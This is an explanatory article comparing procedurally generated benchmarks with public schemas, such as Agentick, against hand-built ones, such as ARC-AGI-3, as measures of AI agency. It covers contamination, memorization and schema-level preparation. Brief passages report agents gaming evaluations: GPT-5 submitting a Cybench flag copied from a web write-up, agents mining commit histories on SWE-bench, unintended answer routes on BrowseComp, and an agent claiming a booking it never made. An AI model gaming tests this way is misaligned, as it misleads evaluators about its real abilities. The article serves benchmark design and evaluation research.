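# Procedurally Generated Tasks with Public Schemas and Hand-Built Benchmarks as Measures of AI Agency

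## What is a generated evaluation task, and what does a public schema reveal?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting in an environment, observing the result and acting again. The environment may be a web browser, a software project or a small game. Developers and independent evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a common scoring rule. Many of them treat the scores as a measure of agency, the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps and adjust to what happens.

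People can design evaluation tasks one at a time, which gives hand-built tasks, or they can write a program, called a generator, that produces as many tasks as they want from one set of rules. If the generator creates the tasks just before a test, no developer can have trained a model on those exact tasks. Researchers often publish the generator's rules, so anyone who reads them knows what kind of task to expect, though the individual tasks can stay secret.

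A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and passes the model's choices on to the environment. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says that, in common usage, an agent is a model plus a harness. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model can do much better or worse in a different harness. The grader is the code, or the second model acting as judge, that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that checks only the closing message can pass an agent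 that booked nothing.

### Agency without an agreed measure

Researchers have not agreed on a measure or a definition of agency. Wooldridge and Jennings complained in 1995 that the word "agent" had no single accepted definition, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes them because the complaint still holds. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes the common core of agency as acting independently, making decisions and influencing an environment in pursuit of goals, with disputes mainly about how much intention, purpose and autonomy this takes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, do not require human-like mental states. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses their definition in its experiments but treats "agent" and "autonomy"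 as nearly interchangeable, since autonomy was the only component the experimenters varied.

The disagreement gets worse when researchers try to turn the core into a scale. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has seven, including social agency, which includes contacting people unprompted, and creative agency, which includes publishing one's own work. An agent that keeps trying until it escapes a maze would score well on goal persistence but get no credit for creative agency.

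Benchmark designers can't wait for this question to be settled, so they pick a breakdown that seems sensible and build tasks for it. *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, divides "agentic intelligence" into four components. Exploration is acting to get information that the environment doesn't simply provide. Modelling is using observations to work out how the environment behaves, well enough to predict what comes next. Goal-setting is working out what to aim for without instructions. Planning and execution is finding a path to the goal and correcting course when something unexpected happens.

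Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, a benchmark from the Mila institute in Montreal that appeared in May 2026, uses six axes instead:

- navigation: finding paths and dodging obstacles (8 kinds of task)
- planning: looking several steps ahead under constraints (9)
- reasoning: inferring rules and resisting misleading rewards (8)
- memory: retaining information while seeing only part of the scene (4)
- generalization: coping with changed rules or noisy observations (3)
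- multi-agent: working with or against scripted characters (5)

Berseth describes these as diagnostic groupings "rather than a validated cognitive taxonomy", and that caution seems right for both lists. The lists overlap only in part. Both include planning, but Agentick has no axis for goal-setting, and its prompt for language models states the objective of every task. ARC-AGI-3 has no separate component for memory or for dealing with other agents. An agent could therefore do well by one list and badly by the other.

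### A generator, step by step

An invented example shows how a generator works. A room is seven cells wide and five high. A wall with one locked door divides it into left and right parts. The agent starts on the left, the exit is on the right, and a key lies somewhere in the room. At each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. It picks up the key by stepping on it, and it can walk through the door only while holding the key.

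That description, together with the ranges from which the program may choose, the format of the grid and the scoring rule, is the schema. The program itself is short:

```
make_room(seed, width = 7, height = 5):
    start the random draws from seed
    repeat:
        wall  <- a column from 3 to width - 2
        door  <- a row in that column
        agent <- an empty cell left of the wall
        exit  <- an empty cell right of the wall
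        key   <- an empty cell on either side
        route <- shortest legal walk: agent, key, door, exit
        if a route exists:
            return room, route, limit = 2 * length(route)

grade(room, limit, moves):
    replay the moves in the room, stopping at the limit
    pass if the agent has reached the exit, otherwise fail
```

The width, the height and the allowed wall columns are the parameters. A larger room or a second door would make a harder setting of the same generator. The seed is a number that starts the random draws. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, so the same seed and the same version of the code always give the same room. Each such room is an instance. Two seeds might give these:

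```
Seed 11              Seed 12
. . . # . . .        . . . A # E .
. . . D . . .        K . . . # . .
. . . # . . .        . . . . # . .
. . K # . . .        . . . . # . .
A . . # . . E        . . . . D . .
```

A agent   K key   D locked door   E exit   # wall   . empty
```

In the room from seed 11, the shortest route takes 3 moves to the key, 3 to the door and 6 to the exit, 12 in all, so the agent has 24 moves before the grader stops counting. In the room from seed 12, the exit is two cells from the agent but on the far side of the wall, so the agent has to move away from the exit to reach it. The shortest route takes 4 moves to the key, 7 to the door and 5 to the exit, 16 in all.

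The line that looks for a route is the solvability check. The program may place the key on either side of the wall, but the agent can't reach a key on the right because it needs that key to get there. If every empty cell is equally likely, this happens in half of the draws, and the check discards those rooms. For the remaining rooms, the route it found also serves as the reference solution, a known way to succeed. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, hand-built or not, because it proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer.

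Random generation can produce unsolvable tasks more than half the time. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) presents a method for generating solvable pairs of tasks and levels to train agents on. Its advantage over random sampling was greatest where a random draw was unlikely to be solvable. Berseth supplies a program that can play each kind of task, but the paper does not describe checking that each new grid is solvable.

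The settings above allow 43,750 different solvable rooms. They form one task family because they share the same rules and differ only in where things are. The room from seed 12 is new to a model that memorized the room from seed 11, but a programmer who knows the rules would find nothing new in it and could solve all 43,750 rooms with a few lines of search code.

Real benchmarks contain rooms much like this one. MiniHack, a toolkit for building small tasks from the dungeon game NetHack, includes *KeyRoom*. In one variant the key, the door and the staircase are always in the same places, and in others they are placed at random. The fixed variant is in effect a single hand-built task, while the random ones are a family with the same rules. Agentick has a similar family called KeyDoorPuzzle. With seed 42 at medium difficulty, its generator makes an 11 by 11 grid in which the agent needs a gold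 key for a gold door, then a red key for a red door, and has 200 steps. According to Agentick's catalogue, *Tasks*, the harder levels require backtracking. Berseth outlines the simple program that plays this family. It walks to the nearest remaining key and, when none is left, walks to the goal.

### Degrees of disclosure

An evaluator who owns the key-and-door generator has to decide how much of it to show. There are four main levels of disclosure, and each includes the ones before it.

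1. Format only. Outsiders learn what the agent will see and what it may do: a grid of symbols and four moves. They do not learn that there is a key, or what the door requires.
2. Schema. They learn the objects, the rules, the ranges and the scoring. This is enough to write a look-alike generator and to train a model on its output, though the look-alike will not reproduce the evaluator's own rooms from a given seed.
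3. Generator code. They can now make genuine rooms in any number, and they can find regularities that the description leaves out. The schema gives the three wall columns equal chances, for instance. But the solvability check discards more rooms when the left part is small, so the wall ends up in column 5 more than twice as often as in column 3.
4. Generator code with the test seeds. They can print the test itself, with the reference solutions.

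The rules stop being secret at the second degree, but the instances can stay secret until the fourth. An evaluator who has disclosed everything can still generate unseen rooms within seconds by drawing new seeds, though this doesn't hide the rules. The degrees also aren't sharply separated. With only 43,750 possible rooms, anyone who has the code can list them all, so keeping the seeds secret protects very little.

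"Public schema" is not a settled term. In its plain sense, a schema that anyone can read before the test, it fits the second, third and fourth degrees. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* uses "task schema" for something else, the template that one AI system must follow when it writes new tasks for another to solve. A single document may also switch between degrees. The launch post for Agentick says that "every run produces a unique layout", so that agents cannot memorize solutions, but later says that every leaderboard submission plays exactly the same published episodes. The first statement describes what the generator can do, not how the official test uses it, so it doesn't show that leaderboard scores rule out memorization.

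### Two running examples

Agentick is at the fourth degree by design. It has 37 task families, all turn-based grid worlds in which the agent can move, interact with an object or wait. Each family has four difficulty levels, from easy to expert. Each level is a range of generator parameters, and harder levels have larger grids, more objects, more constraints and longer episodes. The program makes every layout, but people chose the 37 sets of rules and the parameter ranges, so "generated" describes the instances much more than the ideas behind them.

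The test seeds come from a published rule. The software fills in the task and difficulty in the text `{task}::{difficulty}::eval` and feeds the result to SHA-256, a standard function that turns text into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same text. The rule yields 25 seeds for each family at each level, so a full test of 37 families at 4 levels has 3,700 episodes. The *Experiments* page of Agentick's documentation shows a function that returns these seeds, so nobody has to calculate them. The page also offers 2,000 separate training seeds per family and level, and warns, "Never train on eval seeds." Compliance depends entirely on good faith, but Berseth published the seeds so that anyone can rerun a result on the identical episodes and see whether it holds.

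Families differ in how many points an episode can bring, so Berseth puts every result on a common scale:

score = (return − random) / (oracle − random)

The return is the reward the agent collected, "random" is the reward from picking moves at random, and "oracle" is the reward the family's reference program collects. Suppose that on one family at one level the random player averages 0.05, the reference program 0.95 and the agent 0.41. The agent's score is (0.41 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40, which puts it 40% of the way from random play to the reference program. An agent can score above 1, because some reference programs fall short of the best play, and an agent that does worse than random scores below 0.

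Berseth's published totals match a plain average of the six category scores, even though the categories contain different numbers of families. Each of the three families in generalization therefore counts three times as much toward the total as each of the nine in planning.

ARC-AGI-3 is close to the other end of the range. It consists of 135 environments, each a small game with several levels, and the Foundation set up an in-house studio to make them. A developer wrote a concept for colleagues to review, built a prototype, tried it on the team and sent it to outside players. The narrow published format consists of a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, up to five keys, an undo and the option of selecting a cell. Nothing moves until the agent acts. The Foundation has also published its design principles and 25 demonstration environments, but the rules of the other 110 are private.

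The agent gets no game-specific instructions. It learns from the standard prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but it has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. To score each level, the Foundation divides the action count of a good but not exceptional first-time human player by the agent's count and squares the result. An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level.

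The designers would not admit the key-and-door room, because they ban recognizable pictures and list keys as an example. They also require novelty, and they test for it by comparing solutions. If one program solves two environments and is at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the environments are probably too similar. The rooms from seeds 11 and 12 fail this test because a single search routine solves both. The Foundation also considers it a design mistake to build an environment around one mechanic that only grows in size or difficulty, which is close to how a generator usually makes a task family harder.

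Both automated players and people tested the hand-built environments. The automated players made up to a million random moves in an environment, which passed only if they beat no level after the tutorial. Human testing cost more. Ten members of the public attempted each environment, and at least two had to finish it independently before the Foundation would consider it. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate environments.

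The designers of the two benchmarks offer different things on the points where generated and hand-built tests compete:

| | Generated, public schema (Agentick) | Hand-built (ARC-AGI-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | A new seed gives a new layout at almost no cost | The environments that count stay out of developers' reach |
| Preparation | Training seeds and example solutions for every family | Unfamiliar rules on first contact |
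| Faults | Open code and a reference program for each family | Human play-testing and automated checks of each environment |
| Coverage | Six separate skills at four controlled levels | Exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning in games without instructions |
| Meaning of the score | A profile of strengths that anyone can reproduce | Efficiency compared with people new to the same game |

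## Do fresh instances prevent contamination?

Contamination occurs when a model sees test instances, their answers or close copies of them before or during the test. This can happen in four ways. The table gives an example of each, using the key-and-door room from seed 12, and shows whether an evaluator could prevent it by drawing a new, secret seed just before the test.

| Route | Example | Does a new secret seed block it? |
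|---|---|---|
| Memorized instance | The training data contained the room and its 16-move solution | Yes, if the generator has enough variety |
| Near-copy in the training data | The training data contained a mirror image of the room, or the same room with other symbols | Only in part, since the new room may have near-copies too |
| Answer found during the test | The agent searches the web and finds a page with the solution | Yes for the solution, but not for the generator's code or a program that solves the whole family |
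| Familiarity with the schema | The developer trained the model on thousands of other key-and-door rooms | No |

Researchers disagree about whether familiarity with the schema is contamination. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) treat learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, and they designed *BeyondBench*, a collection of generated reasoning problems, to measure it. That seems reasonable for testing whether a model can carry out an algorithm, but less so for testing agency, where the evaluator may want to know how an agent copes with rules it has never seen.

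### Memorized fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Hand-built tasks are the most exposed to memorization because they are hard to replace once they are public. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent gets a real bug report and has to change the code to pass hidden tests, which check that the bug is fixed and that the rest of the program still works. The reference solution is the fix that a human programmer wrote at the time, and many developers train models on these public projects.

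OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

The first sign of exposure was that OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, a Django task, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the bug report did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

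OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task for 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference fix and could change its approach along the way, and another model checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models had memorized details of at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that the fix had changed and quoted the programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. OpenAI published one such example per model, but not the share of the 500 tasks that each could reproduce. The audit shows that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much that exposure raised their scores.

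For the faulty tests, OpenAI looked at the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and demanded details of one particular solution. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report.
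- In 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

A strong model had struggled on these tasks, so the rate can't be extrapolated to the other 362. Even if all 362 were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

The faults also make memorization more valuable. A correct repair for the `get_annotation` task can fail because it uses a different name from the original fix, and an agent that remembers that fix knows which name to use. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

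Careful review had not prevented any of this. Three experts had independently checked each task before OpenAI selected the 500 from a pool of 1,699. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found rarer and milder contamination and no model recited a complete fix word for word. But 731 of that benchmark's tasks are also public. OpenAI later audited those tasks too and reported that leading models' pass rate on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

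### Why an exact repeat is unlikely

A generator can make memorization useless by sheer numbers. BeyondBench has 44 kinds of problem, from adding up lists of numbers to Sudoku, and Srivastava and colleagues claim more than 10¹⁵ possible instances for each. Suppose that a kind of problem has exactly 10¹⁵ instances, all equally likely, and that a model saw 10⁹ different ones in training. The chance that it has seen any particular new instance is

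10⁹ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million. In a test of 1,000 new instances, the expected number of repeats is 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.001. An evaluator would have to run about a thousand such tests to expect a single repeat, and one repeat in a thousand instances would hardly move the score.

Srivastava and colleagues also derive a general formula. Let M be the number of possible instances, n the number in the test and N the number of random draws that went into the training data. Each draw misses the whole test with probability 1 − n/M, so the probability of at least one repeat is

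1 − (1 − n/M)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−nN/M)

In the example above, nN/M is 0.001, and the probability of at least one repeat is about 0.1%. Their own example has a benchmark of 10⁴ problems from a universe of 10¹², with 10¹¹ training draws, so nN/M is 1,000 and at least one repeat is practically certain. A single repeat among 10,000 problems would be harmless, so the expected number of test problems in the training data is a more useful figure. It is n(1 − e^(−N/M)), or about 950 of the 10,000.

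### Where the count fails

The 10¹⁵ is a count of inputs to the generator. Srivastava and colleagues multiply the number of parameter settings by the number of seeds and treat each combination as a different problem, but different seeds can produce the same problem. If the key-and-door generator accepts 64-bit seeds, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible seeds but only 43,750 solvable rooms. A million random draws would almost certainly include all of these rooms.

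Some of BeyondBench's tasks have enough variety. Even its shortest arithmetic lists, with eight whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, can take about 2.6 × 10²⁶ forms. Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving discs between pegs, seems to have far fewer possible instances. Srivastava and colleagues claim more than 10¹⁸, based on 3 to 12 discs, random starting positions and letters as names for the pegs. With three pegs and the usual rules, there are about 800,000 starting positions. Naming the pegs with three different letters doesn't make a new puzzle, and even counting those variations brings the total to only about 12 billion. That is 80 million times smaller than the claim, unless the generator varies something else.

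The simple formula also assumes that every instance is equally likely to appear in training data. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this is wrong in practice, because popular problems recur, websites copy one another and developers deliberately include certain collections. Their more exact version replaces n/M with q, the probability that a random training item belongs to the test, so the risk depends on qN. For a well-known puzzle at a standard size, q can be far larger than n/M.

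This arithmetic is irrelevant if a developer knows the test seeds. Berseth published the seeds for Agentick, so a developer could generate all 3,700 official episodes (the launch post's figure of 3,800 is an error) and record what the reference program does in each. BeyondBench has a similar weakness. Its software can draw a random seed, but Srivastava and colleagues used seed 42 for the standard evaluation set in their training experiments, and they published that number.

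Ren, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A2utoLPBench*, propose a rule for choosing seeds: pick the range after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing more went into its training data. Their generator produces word problems in linear programming, which means finding the largest value of a quantity under several limits. It works backwards from the answer. Suppose it picks the solution x = 2, y = 3 and two limits that this solution exactly reaches:

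x + y ≤ 5
x + 2y ≤ 8

It then multiplies each limit by a random positive weight and adds the results to get the quantity to maximize. If both weights are 1, this quantity is 2x + 3y. The same addition proves that 2x + 3y can't exceed 5 + 8 = 13, which is its value at the chosen solution. The generator therefore has the right answer without solving the problem. A language model then turns the numbers into a story.

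Ren and colleagues argue that a batch generated from a seed range chosen after the cutoff cannot have appeared in the model's training data. They accept that the 256 problems they released can leak into the data of later models. But choosing the range after the cutoff isn't quite enough, because the generator is public. If a developer ran it on seeds 1 to 1,000,000 before the cutoff, an evaluator who later chose seeds 5,001 to 5,256 would be using problems that the developer had already generated. The evaluator should also draw the seeds at random from a very large range and keep them secret until the test is over.

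Even then, a model can learn from the schema that the chosen solution reaches every limit exactly, whatever the seed. It can then replace each ≤ with = and, if there are enough limits, solve a set of equations without optimizing.

### Near-copies in the training data

Developers can remove exact copies of test items by searching their training data for matching text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues studied the copies this search misses in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the two look.

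To find out how common these duplicates are, they searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the earlier data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program first picked out the passages closest in content to each test item, and a language model then judged which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The filters that developers normally use removed few of these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

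Spiesberger and colleagues then measured what duplicates do to scores. They split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 further on copies of one half and tested it on both. They also tested it on a related benchmark, to see whether any improvement went further. These are the main results, in percent correct:

| Benchmark and extra training | Half with copies in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
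|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | n/a | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (regenerated) | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, none | n/a | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, none | n/a | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
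| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The "Other half" column is the most relevant to generated benchmarks, because the extra training included no copies of those items, much as training data contains no exact copy of a fresh instance. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy on that half still rose by about 20 points. Accuracy on the related benchmark did not change, which suggests that the model had learned how to do MuSR and little else. This evidence is weak, however, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark even before the extra training.

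The effect of training on duplicates varies a lot. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, paraphrased duplicates had almost no effect, and duplicates with a heavier mix of changes lowered accuracy to about 28%. Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set had also slipped into Olmo 3's training data before the experiment began. On MBPP, the improvement did carry over to the related benchmark, so the model seems to have learned some general programming from those duplicates.

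A further experiment used a dose of duplicates that the researchers consider realistic. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including 500 MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data. For Olmo, part of the difference arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth pass. The dose is also generous because it assumes that MuSR items are duplicated as often as MBPP items, although the researchers found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data.

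Near-copies are unavoidable in a generated task family. One search routine solves every key-and-door room, so each room is in effect a semantic duplicate of the others, and new seeds only produce more duplicates. When Srivastava and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 66,000 BeyondBench problems from seed 123, its accuracy on the problems from seed 42 rose from 36.1% to 57.4%.

### Answers found during the test

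An agent with web access can also find an answer that was never in its training data. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this search-time contamination, which occurs when the agent's search returns the test question, or something very close to it, together with the answer. NIST, the American standards institute, later wrote that performance fell by about 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a website that stores many benchmarks. The study reports that drop only for the contaminated questions. Agents found answers on the site for about 3% of all questions, so blocking it could lower the overall score by at most about 3 points.

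The problem seems worse for older benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an agent on six sets of medical questions and checked what it had retrieved. On MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, the agent came across the answers to about 24% of the questions. On the newer MedXpertQA, the figure was about 1%. They estimate that retrieving leaked answers inflates scores by up to 4%, assuming that questions with and without leaked answers are about equally hard.

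Agents that act on a computer have more ways to look up answers. NIST examined attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the web in three cases and o3 had in one. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a published write-up and submitted the secret string that proves success. On SWE-bench Verified, agents have searched a project's commit history for later versions of the code.

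A leaked answer doesn't always change the result. In BrowseComp, a web research test, Anthropic found 11 problems whose answers Claude Opus 4.6 had reached in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems, the model still solved 8 of the 11, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Fresh instances protect well against this kind of contamination. Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-5 web search on three fixed sets of mathematics problems, and its scores rose by 16 to 17 points. On the hard problems in BeyondBench, the gain was 0.5 points in one of their tables and 1.5 in another. Some of the gain on the fixed sets may be legitimate, since a search can also turn up a useful method. A program that solves the general problem still works on a new instance, even though the answer can't be looked up. When GPT-5 could run code instead of searching the web,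 its score on the same hard problems rose from 50.3% to 67.2%.

If the generator is public, an agent that can browse the web and run programs could also download it, find the seed that reproduces its task and read off the solution. With Agentick's official seeds, it would have to try at most 25 for each family and level. Agentick's built-in harnesses don't give the model these tools; it can only choose the next move. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments for agents that have them.

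### Can an evaluator detect a leak?

Researchers can look for memorization by comparing scores on public items with scores on new items of the same kind. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic word problems in the style of the public benchmark GSM8K. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest hardly dropped. In the same year a team at Apple released GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Scores dropped and varied between versions, which the team took as a sign of weak reasoning. Critics replied that chance alone would produce much of the variation. If a model solves 80% of such problems, its score on 100 of them has a standard error of 4 points, so scores of 76% on one version and 84% on another could differ by chance alone.

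Other researchers look for a fall in scores on material that appeared after the training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues found that this signal depends heavily on how the questions are made. Questions written by a language model showed a very different pattern over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the same generator and settings to make the questions from before and after the cutoff.

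PARAMETR-Bench, which a particle physicist built, generates fresh instances of its tasks. Its agents analyse scientific data in a closed environment without internet access. In one task, the agent receives simulated detector readings and has to find the mass of an unknown particle. The generator picks a new mass for each instance. A second model grades the work against a checklist that the generator fills in with the correct values.

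The builder published four seeds, along with the data and correct answers they produce, to make them as likely as possible to appear in future training data. Another four seeds remain private. Both sets cover the same four tasks at the same difficulty, so each has 16 instances. In May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro took both sets to provide a baseline. If a later model does better on the public seeds than on the private ones, it has probably seen the published data. The builder has published only the baseline so far, and the comparison requires models with newer training data.

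The experiment is probably too small to find anything but a huge effect. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that a model's score varies between instances with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is an assumption. The difference between the averages of two sets of 16 then has a standard error of

0.25 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 0.088

By the usual convention, an experiment can reliably detect a gap if it would find it in 80% of repetitions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That takes a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, here 0.25, or 25 points. To detect a gap of 5 points, each set would need

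2 × (2.8 × 0.25 / 0.05)² = 392

instances, which is 98 seeds per task where the builder used four. Comparing the seeds within each task would help, because some tasks are harder than others and that difference would drop out. But even if this cut the standard deviation to 0.15, the smallest detectable gap would be about 15 points.

Each run also produced about 1,900 pass-or-fail judgments per model, but these are not independent. They come from only 16 instances, with about 119 judgments each, and one early mistake can cause many failures on the same instance. For example, an agent that misreads the detector's layout will get the particle tracks wrong, and then the mass. The standard correction divides the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per instance and ρ is the correlation between two judgments on the same instance. With m = 119 and ρ = 0.25, the divisor is 30.5,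 so the 1,900 judgments carry about as much information as 62 independent ones. If the model passes about half of them, the smallest detectable gap is again about 25 points, compared with about 4.5 points if all 1,900 were independent.

With 16 instances per set, a null result would rule out only a very large gap, although the builder would take it as evidence that the benchmark withstands direct exposure. The comparison would also miss one kind of contamination at any sample size. If a model learns the whole family from the published instances, its scores rise on the private seeds as well. This happened on MuSR, where exact copies of half the items raised accuracy from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other. Comparing the two halves would have shown a gap of 0.6 points and missed a rise of more than 20. Detecting that rise requires a comparison from outside the family, so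 Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside every score.

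## What happens when developers prepare for a known schema?

A developer can prepare for the rules of a test even if the test uses new seeds. Schema-level preparation means training a model, or designing a harness, for a known schema without seeing the test instances.

### The training loop

A public generator produces practice tasks as easily as test tasks. To prepare for the key-and-door rooms, a developer would:

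1. draw 10,000 seeds and generate the rooms
2. have the model attempt each room eight times
3. run the grader and keep the attempts that reached the exit
4. train the model on those attempts
5. start again with new seeds, moving to larger rooms once the small ones are easy

Nobody has to write tasks or mark answers, and the model can start with a low success rate. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, so the first round yields correct solutions to about 3,400 of 10,000 rooms. If the model never succeeds, the developer can train it on the generator's own reference solutions instead.

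Many developers use reinforcement learning, which also learns from the failures. In one common method, called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt gets a value relative to the others:

value = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, two successes in eight attempts give an average reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each success then gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the moves in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts in a room fail, every reward equals the average and those attempts don't change the model.

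A generator with adjustable difficulty is especially useful for preparation. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to spell words backwards using *Reasoning Gym*, their library of more than 100 generators for reasoning problems. The model began with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones whenever its performance passed 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster than a model that practised on all lengths from the start, and it ended up better even on the longest words.

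Agentick gives developers most of what they need to generate practice tasks, solve them and train on the solutions. Its training seeds produce 296,000 practice episodes, and its reference programs can play them. A developer who has only the schema can do the same with a generator that makes similar tasks. Developers can also prepare for a hand-built benchmark in a similar way. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can ask a model to invent tasks in the style of the public examples, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. This process can produce millions of tasks, enough that nearly everything in the test resembles something in training.

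### New levels of the same game

Researchers in reinforcement learning studied this kind of preparation before language models could act as agents. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple platform game called CoinRun. The character starts on the far left of a level and has to reach a coin on the far right without touching an obstacle. A seed determines each level. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one agent on an unlimited supply, then tested all of them on levels they had never played. Every agent got the same amount of practice, 256 million time steps. These are the results for the larger of their two main networks:

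| Levels available in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent trained on 100 levels had largely memorized them and did worse on new ones. An agent trained on about two million different levels, drawn from an unlimited supply, did no worse on new levels than on those it had trained on.

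The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap closed only with training on about 128,000 mazes. A developer could train on all 43,750 key-and-door rooms.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues) extended the experiment to 16 generated games, together called Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In another experiment, agents trained on the same levels in the same order every time. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

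The standard Procgen test of generalization therefore allows only 500 training levels per game and scores the agent on the full range of levels. Without this limit, the agent can practise until new levels are no longer unfamiliar, as in the last row of the CoinRun table. But the limit works only if researchers agree to respect it, and an evaluator who publishes a generator and tests someone else's finished model cannot rely on the developer having done so.

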